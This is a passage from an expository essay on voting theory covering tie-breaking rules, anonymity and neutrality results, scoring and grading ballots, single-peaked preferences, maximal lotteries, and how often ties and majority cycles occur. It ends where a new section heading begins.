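Xia proves that there is always a single tie-breaking rule that is fair at every profile that is not problematic. This needs proof because a fair choice at one profile might conflict with a choice at another. Xia sorts the profiles into classes whose members differ only in the names of the voters and options, then takes one profile from each class and chooses a winning option that stays in place under every relabelling that preserves the counts. Relabelling that choice gives the winner at every other profile in the class.

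This construction usually leaves some freedom. The nine voters' Borda tie between a and b is not symmetric, so a fair tie-breaking rule could elect either one. It could elect b even though six of the nine voters prefer a, as long as it makes the corresponding choice whenever the same ballots appear under different names. Anonymity and neutrality require only this consistency, so a group that also wants its tie-breaking rule to follow the majority has to add that requirement.

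### From one winner to a full ranking

Some groups need a strict ranking of all the options, for instance to fill several posts in order of merit. Bubboloni and Gori proved in 2014 that a ranking procedure can be anonymous, neutral and resolute exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1. Moulin's requirement for electing a single winner is the same, but his result also assumes the Pareto condition.

The conflict arises whenever the number of options is at least as large as the smallest divisor greater than 1 of the number of voters. The introduction to Xia's paper uses "greater than" instead of "at least", which must be a slip, because the conflict exists with two voters and two options, where the number of options and the smallest divisor are both 2. Xia's general theorem agrees with Bubboloni and Gori.

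With only two voters and three options, an anonymous and neutral rule can always elect a single winner, because 3 is not a sum of twos. But no such rule can always produce a strict ranking, because gcd(2, 6) = 2, where 6 is the number of possible strict rankings. There are only five kinds of profile in this case if we ignore the names of voters and options.

| Ballots | Options that can trade names | Possible single winners | Is a strict ranking possible? |
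|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and a, b, c | None | Any | Yes |
| a, b, c and a, c, b | b and c | a | No |
| a, b, c and b, a, c | a and b | c | No |
| a, b, c and c, b, a | a and c | b | No |
| a, b, c and b, c, a | None | Any | Yes |

In the second row both voters rank a first, so the group can elect a. The ballots don't settle second place, but that matters only if the group has to fill it. In the third row the only possible single winner is c, the last choice of both voters. If the group requires the Pareto condition, which rules out c, a and b must tie.

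### What the ballots cannot distinguish

The preprint *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends this kind of argument beyond elections. Its input is a ranking that contains ties, together with any data that might help to break them, such as ballots, chess results or football scores. An input is symmetric if some relabelling moves at least one option or competitor but changes neither the ranking nor the data. Suppose football teams A, B and C are level on points and have identical results against everyone else, while A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by one goal. No formula based on those results can separate them.

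Feys first proves that no procedure can treat all options alike and always return a strict ranking if even one symmetric input can occur. Suppose a relabelling turns x into y but leaves the input unchanged, and the procedure ranks x above y. The relabelling cannot change the ranking either, so y must be above the option that y turns into, and so on. Repeating the relabelling eventually leads back to x, which would then be above itself. The same contradiction follows if the procedure ranks y above x.

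Feys considers this theorem stronger than the earlier results because it does not depend on the numbers of voters and options. That is true only if a symmetric input can occur, and none can when exactly five voters submit strict rankings of three options. For elections, Feys's symmetric input is the case where nobody votes. His theorem therefore applies to a procedure that must handle any turnout, including zero, but a committee with fixed membership and compulsory voting can still avoid the conflict if its numbers of members and options rule out a symmetric input.

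Feys next describes what a procedure can report without adding distinctions between options that the input doesn't support. Two options belong to the same block exactly when some relabelling turns one into the other and leaves the input unchanged. The three-voter cycle gives one block containing a, b and c. The nine-voter profile with the Borda tie gives three blocks of one option each. Ann's ranking a, b, c and Bob's ranking c, b, a together give one block containing a and c, and another containing b. Feys proves that this is the only partition that meets two axioms, but the result is modest, since one axiom keeps interchangeable options together and the other separates all the rest. The partition is still useful as a record of the distinctions the ballots can support.

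The preprint's last main theorem is that every reasonable strict procedure consists of this partition plus what Feys calls an arbitrary completion. The completion orders the options within each block and any blocks that are tied in the original ranking.

"Reasonable" here means that the options in a block stay next to each other in the final ranking. Some ordinary procedures fail this condition, including plain alphabetical tie-breaking, which Feys mentions as a typical completion. When Ann votes a, b, c and Bob votes c, b, a, Borda ties all three options. Alphabetical order then gives a, b, c, which puts b between a and c, the two members of a block.

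Calling the order of the blocks arbitrary is also too strong, because the ballots can determine it. In one of Feys's examples, there are eight voters, and two submit each of these rankings: a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, d, c. The blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}. Feys counts eight completions, from two ways to order the blocks and four ways to order the options inside them, and considers them equally justified. But every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d, so the Pareto condition eliminates the four completions that put {c, d} first, and only the order within each block has to come from outside the ballots.

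Feys suggests that Arrow's theorem is an instance of the same phenomenon, but leaves the proof to future work.

### Giving up a little equality

A group may be able to resolve the conflict without giving up much equality. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and require equal treatment only within each one. Any rule that is neutral and treats voters alike within each subcommittee can then be paired with a tie-breaking rule that has the same properties, provided that no prime number up to the number of options divides the size of every subcommittee.

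Singling out a chair always satisfies this condition, because the chair forms a subcommittee of one and no prime divides 1. The chair's ballot is then identifiable, and any relabelling that moves an option changes the chair's strict ranking, so no profile remains symmetric. Nine members choosing among four options could also satisfy the condition by dividing into groups of four and five, since no prime divides both numbers.

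Ozkes and Sanver propose relaxing the equal treatment of options instead. Their condition, consequential neutrality, requires only that each option win at the same number of profiles. Nine voters and four options can meet it together with anonymity, resoluteness and the Pareto condition. Iterative plurality produces only three-way ties in this case, so it is enough to assign a winner to each possible set of three:

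- a wins ties among a, b and c
- b wins ties among b, c and d
- c wins ties among c, d and a
- d wins ties among d, a and b

Each option wins one of the four kinds of tie, and there are equally many ties of each kind because the main rule is neutral. But in any particular tie, an option still wins because of its name.

A rule can also choose badly even if each option wins in the same number of profiles. With two voters and two options, there are four profiles, so each option must win in two. The two profiles in which the voters disagree have the same ballot counts, so under anonymity they must have the same winner, say a. Then b must win in the other two, including the one in which both voters prefer a.

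### When a tie-breaking rule is necessary

If the number of options can be written as a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1, every anonymous and neutral rule returns more than one winner on at least one profile. A group that must always choose a single option then has to specify in advance how to break such ties. Any tie-breaking rule will favour some voter or option, or use chance or information from outside the ballots. It affects the outcome only on profiles where the main rule returns more than one winner.

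With two voters and three options, there are 36 possible profiles. If the group wants anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition, a tie is unavoidable in only six of them, those in which the voters agree on the last choice but disagree about the first. In the other 30, a suitable main rule can produce a single winner without a tie-breaking rule.

Organisers of public elections do not know the turnout in advance, and voters can often leave some candidates unranked. Incomplete ballots remove many of the cases in which equal treatment and a single winner are compatible. Seven voters who fully rank five options face no conflict, since the only divisor of 7 greater than 1 is 7 itself. But if voters may name a single option, two could vote for a, two for b, and one each for c, d and e. Swapping a and b while rotating c, d and e leaves the counts unchanged but moves every option.

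Xia proves that when voters may rank any number of options up to some limit, the conflict exists for every sufficiently large electorate if there are five options, or seven or more. One of his examples is the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City, in which close to a million voters could each rank up to five of 13 candidates. With 13 candidates, his theorem guarantees the conflict for any electorate of at least 85 voters, so New York needed a provision for ties.

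## Whether scores, restricted preferences, several winners or chance avoid the problem

The proofs so far apply to groups that collect rankings, accept any ranking a voter submits, and want one winner without using chance. A group could instead ask for scores, rely on voters' preferences following a common pattern, accept several winners, or hold a lottery. Each proposal has serious defenders, but a group that avoids Arrow's theorem in one of these ways may still need a tie-breaking rule.

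### Adding scores

Suppose the three voters whose rankings form a cycle score the options from 0 to 10.

| Voter | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 13 |

The totals rank a above b above c, and they cannot form a cycle because they are numbers. An option that every voter scores higher has a higher total, and no single voter always prevails. Independence, restated for scores, requires the group's ranking of a against c to depend only on the scores for a and c. Totals meet this condition, so a still leads c by 18 to 13 if all three voters cut b to zero. Adding scores therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions in their restated form. It ranks a above c, although two of the three voters prefer c, because voter 1 prefers a by 10 points while the others prefer c by only 3 and 2.

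John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. As Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, he assumed that the group and all its members compare lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem considers one profile of preferences at a time, so a person's weight may depend on the profile, and the theorem does not require the weights to be equal.

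Arrow did not think that adding utilities made sense. He described utility as a "psychic magnitude" in one person's mind and saw no way to add it to someone else's. If we multiply voter 2's scores in the table by three, they become 0, 30 and 9, and b wins with 36 points to 19 for c and 18 for a. Voter 2's ranking and relative strengths of preference do not change. Unless something fixes the size of a point for each voter, there is no reason to prefer one set of scores to the other.

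Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that information about strength of preference does not avoid the impossibility unless it is comparable between people. Independence allows the group to use only each voter's scores for a and b when it ranks a against b. If we may stretch and shift each voter's scale separately, scores of 10 and 6 can become 1 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order. The scores then give the group no more information than rankings would.

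One response is to require every voter to give 10 to their favourite option and 0 to their least favourite, as the three voters above did. Adding scores on such a common range is called relative utilitarianism. It stipulates that the voters' scales are equal, but it violates independence. If b withdraws and the voters stretch their remaining scores to fill the range, voter 1 gives 10 to a and 0 to c, while voters 2 and 3 do the opposite. Option c then wins by 20 to 10, although a led c by 18 to 13 when b was available.

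Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that voters give each option a grade such as "good" or "acceptable" instead of a number. The group can then rank options by their median grade, which requires no addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that median grading meets the restated conditions when the number of voters is odd. It also reports that Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover such ballots. But voters need to understand the grades in the same way. Michael Morreau showed that if people may have very different thresholds for calling something good, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

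People seem to share some understanding of words like "good" and "terrible", so Arrow's original objection was probably too sweeping. But scores and grades avoid his theorem's result only to the extent that people share this understanding, and the ballots alone cannot establish that they do.

### Equal totals and small errors

Suppose Ann gives 10 points to a and none to b, and Bob does the reverse. Both options total 10, and the ballots are as symmetric as Ann's and Bob's rankings were, so equal treatment still rules out choosing either option. Even a perfect comparison of their feelings would not help, because their feelings are equally strong.

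Scoring also allows ties that strict rankings can prevent. Three voters who strictly rank two options cannot tie under majority rule, but if they score the options, one can give 10–0, another 0–10 and the third 5–5, which produces a tie. Because voters may give every option the same score, a symmetric tie is possible with any number of voters.

A finer scale makes exact ties less common, but then small errors can decide close contests. Suppose 100 voters score two options, and each score differs from the voter's considered opinion by an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.1 points. If a's true lead is one point, a wins only about 56% of the time. If the voters report scores to a hundredth of a point, an exact tie occurs only about once in 1,800 such contests, even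 though the result is little more reliable than a coin toss. To win 95% of the time, a would need a true lead of about 12 points.

Declaring a tie whenever two totals are within 12 points of each other can produce intransitive ties, which Arrow's social ordering condition forbids. If the totals are 700 for a, 692 for b and 684 for c, then a ties with b and b ties with c, but a beats c. The group would also need a tie-breaking rule more often than before.

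### Preferences with a single peak

In many decisions, the options, such as different amounts to spend on a firehouse, have a natural order. Voters have single-peaked preferences if each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule then ranks the options without cycles if the number of voters is odd, and that the median voter's favourite comes first.

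Suppose five voters' favourite amounts are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 million dollars. The median, 2 million, beats any larger amount because the three voters with favourites of 1, 2 and 2 million all prefer it. It beats 1 million because everyone except the first voter prefers it. If we remove 2 million from the options, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so another option beats all the rest. Repeating this step gives a complete ranking.

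On these preferences, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. It also returns a single winner while treating all voters equally and all options equally. This is impossible in general with three voters and three options, but it is possible here because the three-voter cycle is not single-peaked. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is never anyone's last choice, but in that cycle, as among the nine voters, each option is someone's last choice.

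A single unusual voter can bring the cycle back. Suppose one voter ranks the amounts 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. A third wants either a proper firehouse or the cheapest one, and ranks them 3, 1, 2. Majorities now prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. The third voter's opinion is reasonable, so a public election could hardly reject the ballot. There is some evidence that discussion before a vote can bring preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern, but a procedure still has to handle cases where it doesn't.

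With an even number of voters, there can be two medians. If four voters' favourites are 1, 2, 3 and 4 million, the voters split evenly between 2 and 3 million. In 1980, Hervé Moulin published a solution that adds a "phantom" voter whose ballot is fixed in advance. A phantom favouring 1 million makes 2 million the median of the five, while one favouring 4 million makes it 3 million. The five ballots always have a single median, and majority rule again meets Arrow's conditions apart from unrestricted domain.

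The phantom's ballot is a tie-breaking rule that the group has to choose before voting. It treats the real voters alike but favours some amounts over others. Placing the phantom at last year's budget, for instance, favours the status quo. If the group can spend any amount, it could instead average the two middle values, 2 and 3 million, to get 2.5 million. This gives voters a reason to cast false ballots, though it may seem fairer. The voter who wants 2 million can claim to want 1 million, which changes the middle values to 1 and 3 million and their average to 2 million. A phantom fixed at 2.5 million also produces 2.5 million, but the same false claim would not change the result.

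Restricting preferences does not help Ann and Bob at all. With only two options, every ranking is single-peaked.

### Returning more than one winner

A rule that returns both a and b when Ann and Bob disagree treats everyone equally. Returning both may be enough for a group that is drawing up a shortlist or can adopt both options. A group that can adopt only one still needs a tie-breaking rule.

Returning several winners also avoids Arrow's theorem on a technicality, because a set of winners is not a social ranking. The difficulty reappears if the group wants to choose consistently from different sets of options. One natural requirement is that an option that wins from a set also wins from any subset that contains it. Suppose the nine voters use a rule that follows the majority when there are only two options.

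- If a is among the winners from all three options, it must also win against c alone, but c beats a.
- If b is among them, it must win against a alone, but a beats b.
- If c is among them, it must win against b alone, but b beats c.

No option can be among the winners, so the group has to give up either this kind of consistency or majority rule for pairs.

The strongest case for allowing several winners comes from the debate about strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three candidates can win, then either the rule has a dictator or a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. One proof uses Arrow's theorem. It starts with a rule under which no voter can gain this way and builds a social ranking from it. To rank two candidates a and b, one moves both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's preference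 between them, and ranks the winner above the other. Doing this for every pair gives a ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must have a dictator, who is also a dictator for the original rule.

A tie-breaking rule can let a voter gain by casting a false ballot. If the three voters in the cycle use plurality and break ties alphabetically, a wins. The voter who ranks the options b, c, a likes this result least, and can elect c by ranking c first. If the rule picks b or c instead, another voter can gain in the same way.

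Several theorists have objected to the assumption of a single winner. *Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) quotes Peter Gärdenfors calling it "rather restrictive and unnatural", along with similar remarks by Jerry Kelly and Alan Taylor. The objection is that the ballots sometimes don't single out a winner, as with Ann and Bob, so a theorem about fair rules should not assume that they do.

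John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a theorem about rules that allow several winners. Voters must then compare sets of winners. Optimists judge a set by its best member, and pessimists judge it by its worst. If there are at least three options, and a rule treats voters alike and lets each option win alone for some set of ballots, then either every voter's first choice is always among the winners, or an optimist or pessimist can sometimes gain from a false ballot. For example, suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and plurality returns all three as winners. If the second voter is a pessimist, she judges this result by a, her last choice. By ranking c first, she makes c the only winner, which she prefers to a.

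A rule that returns every voter's first choice escapes the theorem, but it would return all three options for the nine voters. In a large electorate, it would usually return every option that has at least one supporter.

Brandt and colleagues obtain a further negative result when voters may be indifferent between options. With at least three voters and three options, if a rule treats voters alike, satisfies a Pareto condition and breaks ties by a fair draw, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. The Pareto condition excludes any option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose one voter prefers a to b and c, another prefers b and c to a, and both are indifferent between b and c. A rule that excludes only what the condition requires returns all three options. If the first voter pretends to prefer b to c, the rule excludes c, and a's chance in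 a fair draw rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

The same conclusion holds if a chair breaks the ties and the voters don't know the chair's preferences. If they do, the main rule and the chair together form a rule with a single winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The objection to that theorem is therefore fair when it concerns the main rule alone, but weak when it concerns a complete procedure that must name one winner.

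### Drawing a voter at random

A lottery can choose a single option without favouring any voter or option in advance. The simplest is random dictatorship, which picks one voter with equal probability and elects that voter's first choice. For the nine voters, it elects option a with probability 4/9, b with 3/9 and c with 2/9.

Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, so voters have no reason to submit false ballots. Gibbard's 1977 work on rules that use chance led to the result that random dictatorships are the only rules that never reward a false ballot and never elect an option when there is another that everyone prefers to it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, attribute this result to Hugo Sonnenschein. Ballots may have different chances of being drawn, but equal treatment of voters requires the chances to be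 the same.

Random dictatorship's main disadvantage is that it ignores everything below first place. An option that every voter ranks second can never win, even if the voters disagree strongly about their first choices. When 51 of 100 voters prefer a to b, b still wins with probability 49%. If a voter has two favourites, the rule also needs a way to choose between them.

### Maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them independently in 1984. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats all the others head to head, that option wins with certainty. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on the majority margins. The margin between two options is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

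Among the nine voters, a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 5, and c beats a by 1. The lottery picks a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, and it must not lose on average to any of the three options.

1. Against a, the lottery loses 3 votes when it draws b and gains 1 when it draws c, so r must be at least 3q.
2. Against b, it gains 3 when it draws a and loses 5 when it draws c, so 3p must be at least 5r.
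3. Against c, it loses 1 when it draws a and gains 5 when it draws b, so 5q must be at least p.

Together, these conditions give r ≥ 3q ≥ 3p/5 ≥ r, so they must all hold with equality, which gives r = 3q and p = 5q. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p = 5/9, q = 1/9 and r = 3/9. The following table checks the result.

| Opponent | Average margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| a | (1/9 × −3) + (3/9 × 1) = 0 |
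| b | (5/9 × 3) + (3/9 × −5) = 0 |
| c | (5/9 × −1) + (1/9 × 5) = 0 |

For any cycle of three options, the same calculation gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the three-voter cycle, all the margins are 1, so each option has probability 1/3.

There is always at least one maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer receives the majority margin from the other. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has an optimal way to randomise.

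Brandl and colleagues also prove that maximal lotteries are the only reasonable rule that meets two kinds of consistency. If the rule allows the same lottery for two separate electorates, it must also allow it for the combined electorate. And if an option is split into near-identical versions, which every voter ranks next to each other, the versions must share its probability in the proportions they would receive in a vote between those versions alone. For example, if a and b each have probability 1/2, and b splits into two versions that would receive 2/3 and 1/3 on their own, the new probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. No reasonably decisive rule that returns only sets of winners can meet both requirements.

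### When several lotteries are maximal

The nine voters have only one maximal lottery, but Ann and Bob have infinitely many. Their votes cancel out, so the margin between a and b is zero and no lottery beats another. Every lottery is therefore maximal, including those that always elect a or always elect b. Swapping a and b turns a lottery that elects a with probability p into one that elects a with probability 1 − p, so only the lottery with p = 1/2 treats the options alike.

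With three options, equal treatment may not determine a single lottery. If Ann ranks the options a, b, c and Bob ranks them c, b, a, all the margins are zero and every lottery is again maximal. The symmetric lotteries give a and c the same probability, but b can have any probability from 0 to 1. Ann and Bob still need a rule for choosing among these lotteries, which range from tossing a coin between a and c to electing b, their common second choice.

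There is only one maximal lottery when an odd number of voters submit strict rankings. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, point out that if there are several maximal lotteries, adding any one voter leaves exactly one. Plurality and Borda do not have this property. But even a unique lottery may give several alternatives a chance of winning, in which case someone still has to conduct the draw.

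### Chance and Arrow's conditions

Introducing chance does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility, which remains with four or more options if voters and the group compare lotteries by expected utility. The 2017 paper on convex preferences avoids it by giving up transitivity. It assumes that people prefer one lottery to another if it is more likely to produce the better of the two results. Exactly one way of combining preferences then treats voters alike and meets versions of independence and the Pareto condition, and the lotteries it ranks highest are called maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies this result to AI alignment, and a training method called Nash learning from human feedback uses a game similar to the one that defines maximal lotteries.

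The group's preferences among a, b and c can still form a cycle, but there is always some lottery to which the group prefers nothing else. Independence applies to these preferences, not to the probabilities of winning. The group prefers c to a, yet a is initially more likely to win. If all nine voters move b to last place, the group's preference between a and c stays the same, but c now beats both other options and wins with certainty.

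The assumption about how people compare lotteries is also open to question. It requires someone who prefers a to b and b to c to choose a lottery with a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of c over getting b for sure, even if b is nearly as good as a and c is a disaster.

### What a draw preserves and what it costs

A fair draw gives Ann and Bob the same chance of getting what they want, which no fixed tie-breaking rule can do. Exchanging their names or relabelling the options leaves the lottery unchanged. After the draw, though, only one of them gets what they wanted.

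Maximal lotteries have other advantages, but a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. Suppose one of the four voters who rank the options a, b, c reports b, a, c instead. The margin of a over b falls from 3 to 1, and a's chance of winning rises from 5/9 to 5/7, while b and c each have a 1/7 chance. Ranking a lower has helped it because c's probability depends on the margin of a over b. Under random dictatorship, the same false ballot would have reduced a's chance by 1/9.

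Whether the lottery takes margins into account also affects the result. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, consider 100 voters, of whom 49 rank the options c, a, b, 48 rank them a, b, c, and 3 rank them b, c, a. A version that counts only who wins each contest gives every option probability 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. The version described above gives b only 4% and c 94%. In their simulations, the lottery often elected one option with certainty. This happened in about three quarters of the profiles with five options and 51 voters, and in 31% with 21 options and 501 voters, though the model they used makes cycles more common than they appear to be in real elections.

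Whether people will accept a lottery depends on what they are deciding. Brandl and colleagues think that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but that coworkers who vote every day on where to have lunch might welcome one. Over many lunches, the results will come close to the lottery's probabilities, while a country electing a president has to live with the result of a single lottery. Voters must also be able to trust that nobody has rigged the lottery.

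If the options are divisible, a group can use the probabilities as shares instead of drawing one winner. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates consider four budget proposals, and the maximal lottery assigns 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C. The delegates can combine the three proposals in these proportions, which gives education 25% of the money. This assumes that they value a mixture of budgets as they would value a lottery over them, which rules out the common view that the first million spent on a service does more good than the tenth. Ann and Bob could likewise each direct half of a shared fund, but they could not divide the choice of a mayor in this way.

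## How often ties occur and how elections and platforms settle them

How much a tie-breaking rule matters depends on how often ties occur. For two options, this is easy to calculate.

### Two options

Suppose an even number n of voters each choose between a and b by tossing a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ equally likely ways for them to vote. The number of ways in which a gets exactly half the votes is the binomial coefficient C(n, n/2), so

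P(tie) = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn)).

If ten voters each choose between two options at random, 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations of votes are ties, or about 25%. With a hundred times as many voters, a tie is only about ten times less likely.

Most electorates favor one alternative. If each voter prefers a with probability p instead of 1/2, the chance of a tie is the value above multiplied by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

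| Voters | p = 50% | p = 50.1% | p = 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 0.78% | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.011% | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

A lean of one percentage point toward one option barely changes the chance of a tie in a committee of ten (or in a panel of ten language models, if they vote independently), but it makes a tie almost impossible among a million voters.

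Before a vote, though, nobody knows the lean exactly. Suppose a's support could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, with every value equally likely. Among 1,000 voters, a would then get between about 450 and 550 votes. One of these roughly 100 totals is a tie, so the chance of a tie is about 1%. Among a million voters, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. A thousand close local contests with 1,000 voters each would therefore produce around ten ties on average, while a tie in a national election would be very unlikely.

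### Cycles among random rankings

Theorists often start from a model called impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a strict ranking and all rankings are equally likely. Three options have six strict rankings, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. A majority cycle requires the ballots abc, bca and cab, or their reversals cba, acb and bac. The voters can divide either set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

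As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle approaches

1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

In a large electorate, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of −1/3 between each pair. The formula gives the probability that all three have the same sign, which produces a cycle. Unlike a tie between two options, a cycle does not become rarer under this model as more people vote.

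The model is unrealistic because it makes all the options equally popular. Suppose instead that each voter has a 51% chance of preferring a to b and a 51% chance of preferring a to c. Among a million voters, a's expected lead over each rival is 20,000 votes, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the margin. Option a will almost certainly beat both, which would rule out a cycle. Few theorists defend the model as a description of voters. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) quote a remark by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann that none of eleven models, including this one, is based on a belief that it might describe actual elections.

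### How quickly unequal treatment becomes rare

Xia avoids relying on one arbitrary model by using smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to study the running time of algorithms. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a given set of distributions that all give every ranking at least some minimum probability. The adversary can coordinate these choices across voters to cause as much trouble as possible. Each voter's ballot is then drawn independently from their assigned distribution.

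For cycles, the result depends on the set of distributions. If no average of these distributions produces a majority cycle, even one with ties, the probability of a cycle falls exponentially as the electorate grows. Otherwise, the adversary can keep that probability above a fixed positive level in arbitrarily large electorates. Impartial culture is an example, with a cycle probability of 8.8%.

Xia also studies how often a rule that always names one winner must violate anonymity or neutrality. Suppose a group uses plurality, Borda or another rule that awards points by position, and breaks ties by a fixed order of options or a fixed voter's ranking. If the adversary can make the rankings uniformly random on average, the probability of a violation is at least of order n^(−1/2) for infinitely many electorate sizes n. The probability of a tie between two options shrinks at the same rate, because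 two equal totals are enough to produce either event.

A tie-breaking rule that uses more of the ballots does much better. Xia proposes finding the rankings that have a unique number of ballots, choosing the most common of these, and electing the tied option it ranks highest. Among the nine voters, four cast the ballot a, b, c, and no other ranking has as many, so a wins the Borda tie. In the three-voter cycle, three rankings have one ballot each and the other three have none, so no ranking has a unique count and the group needs a backup rule.

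The backup rule is needed only if every ranking is chosen by exactly as many voters as some other ranking. With three options there are six rankings, so this requires at least three separate equalities. Each equality contributes a factor of about n^(−1/2), where n is the number of voters, so the probability of a violation is at most of order n^(−3/2). With four options there are 24 rankings, so at least twelve equalities are needed and the bound is of order n^(−6). Multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides n^(−1/2) by ten, n^(−3/2) by a thousand and n^(−6) by a trillion. These are only rates of decline, so they do not give the probability of a violation in any particular committee.

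No tie-breaking rule can improve on this rate when the number of options is even. With three options, the best possible rate is n^(−2), because equal treatment conflicts with choosing a single winner only when four equalities hold. Xia's rule sometimes uses its backup unnecessarily. For example, if Ann ranks the options a, b, c and Bob ranks them c, b, a, no ranking has a unique count, so the rule uses its backup even though electing b would treat everyone equally.

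### What surveys and ballots show

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, studied how common cycles are in practice, using data on 253 national elections in 59 countries. Because they did not have the voters' ballots, they used surveys in which more than 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then checked whether some party or candidate beat all the others head to head.

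None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented this, and one of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. Impartial culture would have predicted about 22 such cycles in total if each election had only three options, and more if there were more options.

The Peruvian cycle is doubtful too. Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents 10,000 times, with replacement, and the cycle appeared in only about a quarter of the samples. When they weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters the survey had under-represented, none of the 10,000 samples contained the cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat every rival in almost 97% of them. In Iceland's 2003 election, about 11% of the samples contained a cycle, mostly because many respondents gave several parties the same rating. This fell to 2% when small random changes to the ratings broke those ties.

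The surveys have limits. They covered at most nine parties or candidates, and most US presidential elections were excluded because respondents had rated only two candidates. Earlier research found likely cycles in the Danish election of 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. Cycles occur, but they seem to be very rare in national elections.

Violations of independence are a separate matter, since an option can beat every rival head to head and still lose under plurality because of who else is standing. In 2020, Dougherty and Heckelman examined how often voting rules violate independence. Sana and colleagues measured how large the violations are, using ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. They removed each candidate in turn, recounted the ballots, and counted how many pairs of the remaining candidates had swapped order.

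Removing one of five candidates leaves six pairs that could change places, so the five possible removals allow at most 30 reversals. The figures below are derived from the scores that Sana and colleagues report for Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022. The last column gives the smallest share of voters who agree with the final ranking on any one pair of candidates.

| Rule | Reversals out of 30 | Lowest agreement on any pair |
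|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | At least 50% |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | At least 50% |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 43% |
| Plurality | 6 | 31% |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 31% |

Scotland uses the single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff for electing several people at once. With all the candidates standing, Cathy McEwan came first under all five rules, and the rules disagreed only about the lower places. Those places matter because Scottish wards elect several councillors.

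Across all the elections, Borda most often had the best scores both for independence and for agreement with majorities. Its violations of independence were usually small. A weakness of the measure is that it counts a swap between the last two candidates as heavily as a change of winner.

### Whether cycles make elections arbitrary

In his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, the political scientist William Riker drew on Arrow's theorem to argue that elections cannot reveal the will of the people, because such a will may not exist. He pointed out that the same preferences can produce different winners under different rules, and that when majorities cycle, whoever controls the order of votes can steer the result. He still thought elections were worth having as a way to remove bad officials.

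In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had presented as cycles and argued that nearly all of them rested on mistaken readings of the evidence. The surveys of 253 elections support him, at least about elections in which people choose among parties or presidential candidates.

The surveys do not refute Riker's point that the voting rule can determine the winner. On the nine voters' ballots, plurality elects a while Borda ties a with b, and statistics on cycles cannot show which rule is right. The surveys also do not cover bodies whose members can write new proposals. Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that when proposals can differ in several respects at once, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any proposal to any other. Riker's worry is therefore more serious for a legislature amending a bill than for a country choosing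 a president.

### An election settled by lot

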